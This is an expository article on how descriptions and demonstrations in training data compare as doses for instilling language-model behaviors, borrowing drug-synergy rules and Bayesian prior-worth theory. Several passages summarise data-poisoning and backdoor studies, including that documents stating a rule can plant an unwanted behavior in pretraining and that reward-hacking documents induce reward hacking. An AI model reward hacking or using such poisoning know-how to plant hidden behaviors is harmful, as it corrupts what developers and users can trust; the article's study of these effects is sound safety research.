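# Descriptions and demonstrations as training data: how much of one equals how much of the other

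## Two kinds of training data and the question of dose

A large language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. How it behaves in conversation depends heavily on what that text contained. A developer who wants a certain behavior can train the model on examples of it or on documents that describe the model as behaving that way. Experiments since 2023 have found that both can work. Researchers know much less about how many documents it takes to match a given number of examples, and whether using both together has more effect than one would expect from each alone.

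### The stages of training

Training runs in stages, each starting from the model the previous stage produced. Pretraining comes first and uses most of the computing power. The model predicts each next token in web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. A token, the unit of text a model reads and predicts, may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. It averages about three quarters of an English word, according to OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens*. The token count for a given text varies between models because they divide text differently.

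The K2 Team (2026), in *K2-Horizon*, pretrained the largest of its six openly released models on 15.1 trillion tokens, then midtrained it on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen data, still using next-token prediction. Midtraining has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the word for any phase between pretraining and the final stages, typically shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning and more specialized in content.

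Fine-tuning on conversations trains the model on pairs of instructions and responses. It maximizes the probability of the response given the instruction (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, 2026), so the model learns to write responses, not instructions. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of copying a given response. A checking program or another model scores the attempts, and the update makes high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning, but the order varies. For example, the K2 Team trained five specialist versions of its largest model by reinforcement learning, merged them, and then fine-tuned the result on demonstrations.

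### Demonstrations and descriptions

Suppose a developer wants a model that always answers in metric units. A demonstration is a training example that shows the model doing this, such as a user asking how long a marathon is and the model answering 42.2 kilometres. A description is a training text that states how the model behaves, or should behave, without showing it. It could be a paragraph in an invented trade magazine reporting that the assistant gives every measurement in metric units, even to customers in the United States.

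The marathon example has the same form as the conversations people will later have with the model, but it covers only one case and doesn't show whether the rule extends to oven temperatures or is only a habit of runners. The magazine paragraph covers every case in one sentence, but to act on it, the model has to connect a third-person statement about some assistant with the next word of its own reply, in a conversation that looks nothing like a magazine.

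Many texts fall between description and demonstration. If the magazine article quotes the assistant's answer about the marathon, the quotation is a small demonstration inside a description. The same goes for a short story with the assistant as a character, or a log file pasted into a report. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built models with hidden flaws for auditors to find, and some of their training documents recount fictional evaluations in which researchers observed the flaw. Such a document can easily end up quoting what the model wrote. Hu, Wright and colleagues deliberately avoided demonstrations in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. Their documents discuss a model that earns high scores by defeating the purpose of a request, but contain no examples of it doing so.

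The training stage also doesn't determine whether a passage is a description or a demonstration. The K2 Team's midtraining data includes records of a model working through tasks with tools, already in chat format, and these are demonstrations even though they appear among ordinary documents. The distinction is harder to draw when the behavior is producing one fixed string of text. A document that states the rule in full has to include the string, so it trains the model on some of the same tokens a demonstration would. A sensible practice is to count any passage where the model's own output exhibits the behavior as a demonstration, wherever it appears, and to report how much of this text there is.

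### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Ordinary text contains few descriptions of a newly invented behavior, so researchers have a language model write them. Synthetic document fine-tuning means training a model on many such documents, all of which treat a particular claim as true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to implant false facts, and several later experiments copied their procedure.

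It starts from a "universe context", several paragraphs about a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A language model uses this to list types of document (news articles, textbooks, academic papers), then ideas for particular documents of each type. It then writes the full texts, criticizes them and revises them. For the metric assistant, the universe context might cover when and why the company adopted the policy, and the corpus might include product reviews, a support forum and a lecture on measurement standards.

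Slocum and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model, on 40,000 of these documents as if they were more pretraining text. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web texts and put a short marker at the start of each synthetic document. The model received the marker as input but was not trained to predict it. Without these two precautions, the model tended to mention the implanted fact when answering unrelated questions.

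Documents of many kinds generalized better than paraphrases of the universe context. This makes it hard to measure a dose by counting documents, since the ten-thousandth may add little that the others lacked. Apollo Research, in *practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in its synthetic data and began giving the writing model lists of things to avoid.

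Document length also makes doses harder to compare. Apollo Research got good results from about 9,600 documents averaging 2,100 tokens, or some 20.5 million tokens. Another recent experiment, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026), used 10,000 documents per fact. Many of the experiments by Slocum and colleagues used documents of around 500 tokens. At that length, 40,000 documents contain nearly as many tokens as Apollo's 9,600, despite being about four times as numerous. A dose should therefore be stated in both documents and tokens. These doses are tiny beside pretraining, since 20 million tokens is a little over a millionth of what the K2 Team's largest model was trained on in its first stage.

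### "Tell, Don't Show"

The comparison between the two kinds of data goes back to *Tell, Don't Show* (Meinke and Evans, 2023), which also called them "demonstrations" and "descriptions". Meinke and Evans asked what a model does when the examples in its training data conflict with statements in the same data.

Their main experiment used Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chat model. The demonstrations taught it to refuse questions about ailing body parts, with replies beginning "Sorry", and to help with broken household objects, with replies beginning "Sure". There were 16 body parts and 16 objects. In each training run the experimenters held back four of each, and the remaining 24 demonstrations formed the dataset D. A second dataset, D+US, added "unrealized descriptions", which were statements about the held-back items, such as that chat bots should always answer questions about the knee. Half called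 for helping and half for refusing. Neither dataset contained demonstrations for these items, so a shift in the model's answers about them had to come from the statements. The experimenters used GPT-4 to generate 200 phrasings for each direction, because earlier work had found that paraphrasing helps models learn from such statements. A third dataset, D+US+RS, also included 200 true statements about the demonstrated items, as evidence that statements of this kind are reliable.

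The measure was the change in the log-odds of "Sure" against "Sorry", relative to the model trained on D alone:

s × [ln(p_M(Sure) / p_M(Sorry)) − ln(p_D(Sure) / p_D(Sorry))]

Here p_M is the probability under the model trained with descriptions, p_D is the probability under the model trained without them, and s is +1 or −1 depending on the direction in which the descriptions were meant to shift the probability. A positive result means the model moved in that direction.

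Over 20 runs, the average for D+US was 0.58 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 0.36. The effect is real but small. With the third dataset the average was 0.42, so its true statements did not help in this task. Meinke and Evans translate 0.58 nats as a rise from a 1% chance of answering to 3%, which seems to be a slip, as the formula gives a little under 2%.

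In a further experiment, models wrote profiles of teachers. In 300 demonstrations, 80% of the teachers from European countries were men and 80% of those from African countries were women, or the reverse. The descriptions made a different claim about countries left out of the demonstrations. They again had a modest effect in the expected direction. The effect persisted when the descriptions avoided the words "male" and "female", which suggests that the models were not only matching keywords.

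Meinke and Evans concluded that descriptions influence a model less than demonstrations do. This is a fair conclusion about their setup, but it does not establish how many descriptions equal one demonstration. They trained no model on descriptions alone and did not vary the number of descriptions or demonstrations. Most importantly, they did not measure how many demonstrations of helpful answers about knees would have moved the log-odds by the same 0.58 nats as the 200 paraphrases. It could have been three or fifty, and we cannot determine which from their data.

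### Poisoned data and the two questions

Data poisoning means planting training data to give a model a behavior its developer does not want. Pretraining is exposed to it because developers collect much of the text from the open web, where anyone can publish. At the end of their paper, Meinke and Evans speculated that an attacker might be able to do this by describing the bad behavior, without demonstrating it.

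In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted an unwanted behavior in pretraining data either through demonstrations or through documents that state it as a rule, using the same number of poisoned tokens in each case. After clean fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the declared rule left the stronger behavior in most configurations, the opposite of the 2023 ranking. The two experiments differ in model, training stage, behavior and data composition, so their results do not contradict each other, but a general rule drawn from the earlier experiment would have wrongly predicted the outcome of the later one. Hu and colleagues varied the dose only for the declarations and did not test mixtures of the two.

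Two questions remain. How many descriptions have the same effect as a given number of demonstrations? Is a mixture of the two superadditive, meaning that its effect is larger than a stated rule predicts from the effects of its parts? Both questions matter for safety because estimates of how much poisoned data an attack requires are usually made for data of only one kind.

Sheshadri and colleagues installed the same 14 behaviors by two routes, using either 3,000 conversations showing the behavior (plus 3,000 ordinary ones) or 40,000 documents. That is about 13 documents per demonstration, but the ratio may not show how many documents have the same effect as one demonstration. The experimenters wanted each route to work and had no need to make the two equal, so either dose may have been several times larger than necessary.

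Even a careful ratio would hold only for a particular strength of effect, because training data has diminishing returns. Hu, Wright and colleagues trained on 92 million tokens of documents in one condition and 150 million in the other, and found that most of the change in behavior had come within roughly the first 59 million. If demonstrations level off at a different point than documents do, the number of documents that replaces one demonstration will differ between a weak effect and a strong one. If documents level off below the strength that demonstrations reach, there may be no such number for the strongest effects. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) shows something similar for prompts, where the number of demonstrations a description is worth depends on how many the model already has.

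The model and the test matter just as much, as the teacher experiment of Meinke and Evans shows. Descriptions shifted the log-odds by 0.52 nats in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 and by 1.46 in the far smaller Llama-2 7B. When the experimenters asked the same Llama model about a country's capital city instead of the country, the shift fell to 0.35. So anyone reporting a rate has to specify the effect, the model and the test for which it holds. They should also say what the remaining demonstrations teach, because in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) replacing 164 of 8,192 ambiguous demonstrations with ones that conflicted with the documents was enough to reverse the documents' effect.

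In an invented example of a mixture, the metric assistant uses metric units in 10% of its answers before training. A batch of documents alone raises this to 20%, and a batch of demonstrations alone raises it to 30%. If the gains add, both batches together should give 40%. A result of 60% would be superadditive by that rule, though another rule might predict more than 40%. There is some reason to expect the two kinds of data to interact. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing the principles they were meant to follow, then fine-tuned them on conversations. Models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the documents changed what the demonstrations taught. This doesn't establish that the combined effect exceeds the sum. To test that, an experimenter has to measure each kind of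 data alone and the mixture, at known doses and on the same test.

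## How to measure one kind of data in units of the other

### Dose curves and equivalent doses

A dose curve plots the strength of a behavior after training against the amount, or dose, of one kind of data. For each point, the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the same saved model on a different dose and gives it the same test. The curves for descriptions and demonstrations start at the same height because a dose of zero leaves the saved model unchanged.

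The equivalent dose of 1,000 descriptions is the number of demonstrations that has the same effect. On a plot of effect against dose, one finds it by moving horizontally from the descriptions curve at 1,000 to the demonstrations curve, and the distance moved measures how far the equivalent dose is from 1,000. A vertical comparison measures the difference in effect at the same dose. Hu, Hu and colleagues made a vertical comparison when they planted the same number of poisoned tokens of each kind. They found which kind was stronger at that dose, but not how much more of the weaker kind would have been needed to match it.

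The exchange rate at a given effect is A/B, where A is the number of descriptions that reach the effect alone and B is the number of demonstrations that do. An invented behavior that the model never shows before training might have these dose curves:

| Answers showing the behavior | Descriptions needed | Demonstrations needed | Descriptions per demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
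| 50% | 4,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 80% | 16,000 | 400 | 40 |

Both columns of doses follow the Hill equation, which pharmacologists fit to most drugs:

effect = M × xⁿ / (xⁿ + hⁿ)

Here x is the dose, M is the maximum effect, h is the dose that gives half of that maximum, and n is the steepness. Both curves have a maximum of 100%. The curve for descriptions has h = 4,000 and n = 1, and the curve for demonstrations has h = 200 and n = 2. Because the curve for demonstrations is steeper, one demonstration matches 10 descriptions for a weak effect and 40 for a strong one.

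The rate is the same at every effect only if the curves are parallel on a logarithmic dose axis. Distance on that axis represents a ratio of doses, because log A − log B = log(A/B), so if A/B is 20 everywhere, the descriptions curve is the demonstrations curve shifted sideways by log 20. Lederer, Dijkstra and Heskes (2018) point out in *Additive Dose Response Models* that Hill curves are parallel only if they have the same steepness and the same maximum. They found significant differences in both across 159 drug pairs from a cancer screen, all of which other researchers had classed as non-interacting. Parallel curves are uncommon even among drugs, and nobody has given a reason to expect them for descriptions and demonstrations.

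Measuring dose in tokens instead of documents changes the rate but not whether the rate is constant. If descriptions average 500 tokens and demonstrations 100, a rate of 20 descriptions per demonstration equals 100 description tokens per demonstration token. On the logarithmic axis, the change of unit only shifts each curve sideways.

A ceiling is a more serious problem. Suppose the descriptions in the example level off at 60% instead of 100%, with h and n as before. Reaching 50% now takes 20,000 descriptions, or 100 per demonstration, and reaching 59% takes 236,000, or nearly a thousand per demonstration. At 60% and above, no number of descriptions is enough, so the exchange rate is undefined. An experimenter who sees only the lower part of the curve may not be able to tell a ceiling from a slow climb. If the largest dose tested falls short of the effect, the experimenter can honestly report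 only a lower bound on the rate.

### What a prompt is worth in training examples

Le Scao and Rush (2021), in *How Many Data Points is a Prompt Worth?*, applied this kind of measurement to language models. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model with 355 million parameters, on classification tasks in two ways. The first added a "head", a new output layer that chooses among the classes without any verbal hint of what they mean. The second used a prompt, which wrapped each example in words that suggest the task, such as a yes-or-no question about a passage followed by a blank for the model to fill. Training sets ranged from 10 examples to the full dataset, with four runs at each size and 1,892 runs in all.

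The measure is the average horizontal distance between the two curves. It equals the area between them, within the band of accuracies that both reach, divided by the height of that band. The area is in units of examples times accuracy, so dividing by accuracy gives a number of examples. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, the prompt was worth 3,506 examples, with a standard deviation of 536. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it was worth 752. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the prompt did worse than the head, so its worth was minus 424.

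The measure almost failed on MultiRC, a reading test. The head never did better than always giving the most common answer, so the two curves had almost no accuracies in common. Le Scao and Rush used the whole region and called the resulting 384 examples a lower bound. The same problem would arise with descriptions that barely change a behavior.

In a control experiment, they replaced the meaningful answer words ("yes", "no") with random first names, which the model had to learn to interpret. On MNLI, this version's advantage over the head was still equal to 3,355 examples, almost all of the original prompt's advantage. On CB, a dataset of 250 examples, the advantage fell from 90 examples to 12. An equivalent dose reflects every difference between the two conditions, including differences of format that have little to do with what the description says.

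The average also depends on the scale used for accuracy. When Le Scao and Rush stretched the scale near the top, where the models have almost finished learning, the prompt's estimated value rose on MNLI and CB and fell on BoolQ and COPA, a test of commonsense reasoning. Stretching changes only how much each part of the band counts toward the average. The horizontal distance at any single accuracy stays the same, because two models with equal accuracy remain equal on every scale. A table of exchange rates between descriptions and demonstrations at several stated effects is therefore safer than one average.

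Le Scao and Rush measured the value of a single prompt, present in both training and use, so they had a curve for examples but none for prompts. Their result gives the value of one description, not a rate for converting amounts of one kind of data into the other. Nguyen and colleagues' effective sample size is a similar horizontal distance, taken at one number of demonstrations, and is also undefined when no number of demonstrations gives a match.

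### An instruction and fifty demonstrations

A robotics experiment came closer to comparing descriptions with demonstrations. In *Using Both Demonstrations and Language Instructions to Efficiently Learn Robotic Tasks*, Yu and Mooney (2022) trained a simulated robot arm to put a named object into a named container. In the main test, the arm learned from 198 of the 300 tasks and then attempted the other 102, which involved objects, colors and shapes absent from the training tasks.

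One version of the controller received a single demonstration of each new task and succeeded in 20.8% of attempts. A version that also received a one-line instruction succeeded in 25.8%. Yu and Mooney then fine-tuned the demonstration-only version on further demonstrations of the new tasks. Its success rate rose to 23.4% with 10 more demonstrations per task, 24.6% with 25, 26.1% with 50 and 32.9% with 100. They concluded that the instruction was worth about 50 demonstrations per task, or about 5,000 over the whole test.

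This figure is much less certain than it sounds, because where a dose curve is nearly flat, as it is here, a small error in the effect becomes a large error in the equivalent dose. Linear interpolation between the neighboring measurements gives a match at about 45 demonstrations. But the success rate with the instruction is 25.8% with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Lowering it by one standard deviation gives a match at about 6 demonstrations, and raising it by one gives about 73. This range ignores the error in the curve itself, which is 2 to 3 points at each dose.

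The controller also received the instruction as an input while it ran, whereas the extra demonstrations changed its parameters. In synthetic document fine-tuning, descriptions and demonstrations both change the parameters, so the figure of 50 doesn't apply there.

The reason the instruction helped may carry over. By itself it gave a success rate of 17.1%, lower than the single demonstration, but adding it to that demonstration helped as much as adding dozens more demonstrations. The instruction specifies whether color or position matters, which is unclear from a demonstration of a cup going into a red container at the front left. The demonstration shows the object, which the instruction may name with a word the arm wasn't trained on. When Yu and Mooney tested with familiar objects and only new colors and shapes, the instruction alone did better than the demonstration alone, at 25.4% against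 20.0%, and the two together scored 31.6%. So the value of a description can depend on which demonstrations come with it, and separate dose curves for descriptions and demonstrations don't show this.

### Loewe's rule for mixtures

To call a mixture superadditive, we need a rule for what it would do if its parts did not interact. Pharmacologists have argued over such rules for about a century. One of the two main rules is named after Loewe, who wrote *Über Kombinationswirkungen* ("On combination effects", 1926) with Muischnek.

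In their review of the field, Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, derive Loewe's rule from two principles. By dose equivalence, a dose of one drug can stand in for the dose of another that has the same effect. By the principle of the sham combination, a drug mixed with itself does not interact, so its doses simply add. Let A descriptions or B demonstrations reach some effect alone, and let a mixture of a descriptions and b demonstrations reach it too. If descriptions exchange for demonstrations at the rate A/B, then the a descriptions stand in for a × B/A demonstrations. Without interaction these and the b real ones should come to B:

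b + a × B/A = B

Dividing by B gives the usual form:

a/A + b/B = 1

The mixture is superadditive if the sum is below 1, meaning it needed less data than the rule predicts, and subadditive if the sum is above 1.

In the invented example, 4,000 descriptions or 200 demonstrations give an effect of 50%. Suppose a mixture of 1,000 descriptions and 100 demonstrations also gives 50%. The mixture uses 1,000/4,000 + 100/200 = 0.75 of the data expected for that effect, so it is superadditive. It has the effect of 200 demonstrations but contains only 150 demonstrations' worth of data. On a graph with the two doses as axes, a straight line from 4,000 descriptions to 200 demonstrations shows every mixture expected to reach 50%. At 100 demonstrations, the line is at 2,000 descriptions, twice as many as this mixture contains.

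Noise can push a sum below 1, so deciding how far below is convincing is a statistical question. Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, simulated noisy experiments with drugs that did not interact. They counted a mixture as synergistic (pharmacologists' term for superadditive) only when the sum fell below 0.5. Even then, curve-fitting errors led to wrong conclusions under some conditions, such as when one drug had a lower maximum effect than the other. A sum of 0.75 from a handful of training runs would therefore be weak evidence of superadditivity.

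Converting between the two also has a problem in principle, which the example was built to show. Its curves are not parallel, so the exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations depends on the size of the effect. Alone, 1,000 descriptions give 20%, and so do 100 demonstrations. If we use that equivalence to convert the descriptions, the mixture of both amounts to 200 demonstrations and should give 50%, which it did. If we convert the demonstrations instead, the mixture amounts to 2,000 descriptions and should give 33%. The same result therefore shows no interaction under the first conversion and a large one under the second. Loewe's equation, solved for the effect of this mixture, predicts just under 40%.

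This happens because the demonstrations curve gets steeper, with the second hundred demonstrations adding more than the first. Converting everything into demonstrations attributes the gain from the steep part to the descriptions. Lederer and colleagues proved that the two conversions agree for all mixtures only if equivalent doses are proportional, which is the same condition as parallel curves. When the doses aren't proportional, they suggest averaging the two predictions, which gives 42% here.

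Sinzger, Vanhoefer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of null models for combination drug therapy*, object that Loewe's equation is not ambiguous, since it fixes one straight line for each effect. They accept that its justification is doubtful when the curves aren't parallel, and report that Loewe also doubted it in that case. They favor a rule that the statistician David Hand proposed in 2000, which builds up the mixture in tiny steps. At each step, each kind of data adds what its own curve would add from the effect already reached. Hand's rule predicts 43% for the example. An observed 50% therefore equals one of these predictions and exceeds most of them by 7 to 17 points.

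Loewe's equation also fails above the lower of the two ceilings. If descriptions level off at 60% and a mixture reaches 80%, A has no value because no amount of descriptions alone can match the mixture. Lederer and colleagues describe a repair that treats A as infinite, so that a/A becomes zero. The mixture then counts as superadditive whenever it needs fewer demonstrations than demonstrations alone would. This criterion is reasonable for descriptions that cannot produce a strong effect by themselves, but it tests only whether they help at all.

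### Bliss's rule, and mixing a thing with itself

The other main rule, from *The toxicity of poisons applied jointly* (Bliss, 1939), doesn't require dose curves. If two poisons act independently, an insect must survive both to survive the mixture, so the survival rates multiply. For training data, a test question counts as surviving if the training did not produce the behavior on it. If descriptions alone produce the behavior on 20% of questions, and demonstrations alone produce it on 20% chosen independently of the first, the mixture should leave 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of questions unaffected and produce the behavior on the other 36%.

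Bliss was careful to treat random scattering as an assumption. The insects most sensitive to one poison may also be the most sensitive to the other, in which case the mixture kills fewer than multiplication predicts. If descriptions and demonstrations changed the model's answers to exactly the same questions, the expected effect of the mixture would be 20% instead of 36%. An experimenter can check the overlap by recording which answers each kind of training changes.

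Bliss did not apply multiplication to every mixture, and described another type of joint action in which one ingredient replaces the other at a constant ratio and the dose curves run parallel, much as in Loewe's rule. In an experiment with house flies, a mixture of nearly four units of pyrethrin to one of rotenone, measured in equally toxic doses, fitted this type. A roughly even mixture of the same two insecticides was significantly more toxic than expected. Whether two ingredients are superadditive can therefore depend on their proportions, so testing one mixture of descriptions and demonstrations would not show whether other mixtures are superadditive.

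Bliss's multiplication rule goes wrong on S-shaped dose curves. Suppose 100 demonstrations produce a behavior in 5% of answers and 200 produce it in 40%. If we treat the 200 as two batches of 100 containing different kinds of data, each batch leaves 95% of answers unaffected, so Bliss's rule predicts an effect of 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 9.75%. The observed 40% is about four times that, so the rule indicates a strong interaction, even though both batches are the same kind of data. Loewe's rule gives 100/200 + 100/200 = 1, which means no interaction. Foucquier and Guedj show the same problem with a simulated drug that has an effect of 25% at one dose and 91% at twice that dose, where Bliss's rule predicts less than half of the 91%.

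Bliss's rule passes this test only when the unaffected share falls exponentially with dose, so that each further item removes the same fraction of what is left. Doubling the dose then squares the unaffected share, as the rule predicts. When returns diminish faster than this, the rule instead overestimates the combined effect. If 100 demonstrations give 40% and 200 give 50%, the rule predicts 64% for the 200, so identical examples appear to conflict with each other.

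Twarog and colleagues measured how often this happens. In 1,000 simulated screens of eight non-interacting drugs, they set the thresholds for Bliss's rule from each drug's mixture with itself, which should have favored the rule. It still classified nearly 40% of the mixtures of two drugs with shallow curves as antagonistic, and 13% to 16% of the mixtures of two drugs with steep curves as synergistic. In a real screen of 22,410 drug combinations, the result from Bliss's rule correlated at 0.57 with the steepness of the individual curves. However, Twarog and colleagues were promoting their own rival method, and their simulations assumed that Loewe's rule was correct.

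*MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics* (2021) disputes that premise. It argues that a drug mixed with itself is a special case biochemically, and that rules built to pass the test have their own bias, which depends on how steep the curve is. The objection has some force for training data, since descriptions and demonstrations may well change a model in different ways. If they do, there is no particular reason to apply a rule made for interchangeable ingredients. But an experiment still needs more than one dose of each, because if the experimenter has not tried doubling the demonstrations, a high score for the mixture may only reflect a steep curve.

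### How the verdict depends on the scale

Even with the doses fixed, whether a mixture counts as superadditive can depend on the choice of scale. Suppose a model shows a bad behavior in 60% of its answers. Training only on descriptions of better conduct lowers this to 40%, and training only on demonstrations lowers it to 30%. There are at least three ways to predict the rate after training on both.

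Subtracting both reductions, 20 points and 30 points, from the starting rate of 60% leaves 10%. Bliss's rule multiplies proportions. Descriptions alone leave two thirds of the bad behavior and demonstrations alone leave half, so together they should leave a third of it, which is a rate of 20%. The remaining method adds changes in log-odds, the scale on which Meinke and Evans reported their results. The odds of the bad behavior start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. Descriptions divide them by 2.25 and demonstrations by 3.5. Dividing by both, which is equivalent to adding the changes in log-odds, gives odds of 0.19, or a rate of 16%.

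Suppose the observed rate is 15%. By subtraction, the mixture is subadditive, since it removed less of the behavior than predicted. By Bliss's rule, the same result is clearly superadditive. On the log-odds scale, it is superadditive by one percentage point, which is about the standard error of a test with 1,000 questions. *Synergy and other ineffective mixture risk definitions* criticizes this dependence on definitions in toxicology, where the mathematics of synergism is "inextricably linked to the prevailing definition of 'no interaction'".

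Subtracting percentage points can predict impossible results. If the two treatments had separately lowered the rate from 60% to 20% and 15%, subtracting both reductions would predict a rate of minus 25% for the combination. Adding effects in log-odds always gives a possible rate, and log-odds are close to the quantities a language model computes before turning them into probabilities. These are reasons to prefer log-odds, but the effects of two kinds of training data may still not add up on that scale. Naming the rule before seeing the results at least prevents an experimenter from choosing it to suit them.

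Loewe's rule avoids the problem because it uses only the doses that reach the same effect, and equal effects stay equal however one stretches the scale. But it requires the dose curves, and every point on them takes a training run. The other rules need only four models, one trained on neither kind of data, two trained on one kind each, and one trained on both.

Some results are large enough that the choice of scale doesn't matter. For the metric assistant (10% before training, 20% with documents, 30% with demonstrations), Bliss's rule predicts 38% for the mixture and log-odds predicts 49%, so a result of 60% would be superadditive by both rules as well as by simple addition. It wouldn't show whether twice as many demonstrations, with no documents, would also have reached 60%. Foucquier and Guedj repeat an old warning that experiments with fewer than three doses of any drug are unlikely to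 demonstrate synergy. For the same reason, a full experiment on training data would need to test several amounts of each kind of data.

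## What statistical theory predicts about a description's worth

A dose curve shows the results of training, but not why a description should be worth five demonstrations or five hundred, or why its worth should change once demonstrations are present. Nguyen and colleagues derived reasons for an ideal reader, a predictor that uses everything in its prompt as well as probability theory allows. Their theory uses a method from Bayesian statistics and treats a description as a "prior" about the task, which is a probability distribution over the possible answers before any data arrive.

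### A description as a number of observations

Statisticians often express the strength of a prior as a number of observations, called its effective sample size. *Predictively Consistent Prior Effective Sample Sizes* (2019) gives the standard cases. For the rate of a yes-or-no event, a Beta(a, b) prior counts as a + b observations. Someone who is as sure about the metric assistant as if they had seen it comply in 18 of 20 answers has roughly a Beta(18, 2) prior, which is worth 20 answers.

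Estimating a mean is the simplest case for a description. Suppose numbers scatter around an unknown mean with a standard deviation of 60. One prompt in the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues describes the mean as coming from a normal distribution with mean 510 and standard deviation 30, then lists two of the numbers, 548 and 431, and asks for the next. The listed numbers are the demonstrations. The best prediction is

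(cm + nȳ) / (c + n)

Here m is the described mean, ȳ is the average of the n demonstrations, and c is the description's precision, measured in demonstrations. Precision is one divided by the variance, so c = 60²/30² = 4. The prediction is (4 × 510 + 2 × 489.5) / 6, or about 503. Its expected squared error is 60²/6 = 600, the same as for six demonstrations without a description. The description is therefore equivalent to four extra demonstrations, regardless of how many demonstrations accompany it.

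In general, the effective sample size of a description that comes with n demonstrations is n* − n, where n* is the number of demonstrations that would give the same error without the description. This is an equivalent dose measured at a particular n. The calculation needs a baseline because no prior is universally free of information, as *Quantifying Observed Prior Impact* (2020) points out. For a language model, the baseline is the prior it already has about the task.

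### Specificity, reliability and coverage

Nguyen and colleagues characterize a description by its specificity and its reliability. Specificity is how little the description leaves open about the task, assuming it describes the right one. It is low for an instruction to write "as an accountant" and high for a step-by-step workflow. Reliability, p, is the probability that the description is about the right task. For example, the magazine article about the metric assistant might concern an older version or another company's product. A description of the right task that is slightly off counts as less specific, not as unreliable.

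One case of the theory is linear regression, in which each output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus noise with variance 1, and the task is the list of d weights. A demonstration is one set of random inputs with its output. Without a description, the reader knows only that each weight is centered on zero with variance τ0², or precision c0 = 1/τ0². A relevant description gives each weight to within about τ, so its specificity is c = 1/τ². The running example has five weights, with τ0² = 10 and c = 100, so the description gives each weight to within about 0.1.

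| Description | Worth before any demonstrations | Worth after 100 | Limit after very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and reliable | 106 (about c + d + 1) | 103 | 99.9 (c − c0) |
| Complete, 90% reliable | 4.7 (near p²d) | 83.5 | 89.9 (just under p(c − c0)) |
| Reliable, covers 3 of 5 weights | 3.2 (about k) | 44.0 | 59.9 (k(c − c0)/d) |

All values are in demonstrations, and k is the number of weights covered. The formulas for a description without demonstrations assume that the reader otherwise knows very little about the task.

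The value of 106 comes from comparing two errors. A complete, reliable description alone leaves an error of d/c. Without a description, t demonstrations leave an error of d/(t − d − 1), if t > d + 1. The two are equal when t = c + d + 1. The extra d + 1 arises because fewer than five demonstrations cannot determine five weights, and because random inputs reveal some combinations of the weights better than others, while the description covers all five evenly from the start. Once the reader has seen many demonstrations, this advantage is gone, and the description contributes only the precision it adds to the baseline, c − c0. *What is your Prior Worth?* (2026) describes a similar gap in models of networks of related variables, where a prior based on a study of a given size need not be worth that many observations.

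If the same description has only a 90% chance of being right, it is worth 4.7 demonstrations instead of 106. A reader without demonstrations cannot check the description and can only hedge, by multiplying each described weight by 0.9. If p is the chance that the description is right, hedging leaves an error of at least (1 − p²)τ0²d, or 9.5 in the example, however precise the description is. A reader with no description and t demonstrations, fewer than d, still has d − t unknown combinations of the weights and an error of about (d − t)τ0². The two errors are equal when t = p²d, which caps the description's worth at about 4.05 demonstrations here. The exact cap is a little higher because the baseline is not completely vague. Raising the specificity from 1 to 100 increases the worth of a reliable description from 5.9 to 106 demonstrations, but increases the worth of one with a 90% chance of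 being right only from 4.1 to 4.7.

The table's values assume normal distributions, but a cap exists for any distributions with finite variance, because a description with a 10% chance of being irrelevant leaves at least 10% of the original error. The cap is higher for tasks with more unknowns. With 50 weights instead of five, the doubted description is worth 40.9 demonstrations.

Demonstrations let the reader check a doubted description. If the outputs match what it implies, the reader can use nearly all of its precision. A reliable but vague description cannot recover in this way. Nguyen and colleagues compare the doubted description with a vague one of specificity 0.52. Both are worth about 4.7 demonstrations at first, but after 100 demonstrations the doubted description is worth 83.5 and the vague one 0.45. The rise starts late, so an experiment with only a few demonstrations could miss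 it. The doubted description is worth 4.6 after three demonstrations, 6.7 after five and 18.5 after eight. While there are fewer demonstrations than weights, most of the remaining error comes from cases in which the description is about the wrong task. A reader without the description needs only a few more demonstrations to match that error, because the error without a description falls steeply until the demonstrations have determined all the weights.

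The worth of a partial description rises for a different reason. If the description covers three of the five weights, the two unknown weights cause almost all the error. Three demonstrations without a description also leave two combinations of weights unknown, so the description is worth about three demonstrations, however exact it is. Once there are enough demonstrations to determine the other two weights, the precision on the covered three starts to matter. Averaging that precision over all five weights gives the limit, k(c − c0)/d. The worth rises only if the description is precise about the weights it covers. With a specificity of 1 instead of 100, the worth of the same partial description falls from 2.9 to 0.6.

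### Substitutes and complements

A complete, trusted description can substitute for demonstrations. It is worth 106 demonstrations on its own, so adding it to 100 demonstrations should have the effect of 206, and the actual effect is 203. The same calculation predicts an effect of about 105 when the doubted description is added to 100 demonstrations and 103 when the partial one is, but the actual effects are 183.5 and 144. An experimenter who found these results would call the last two combinations superadditive.

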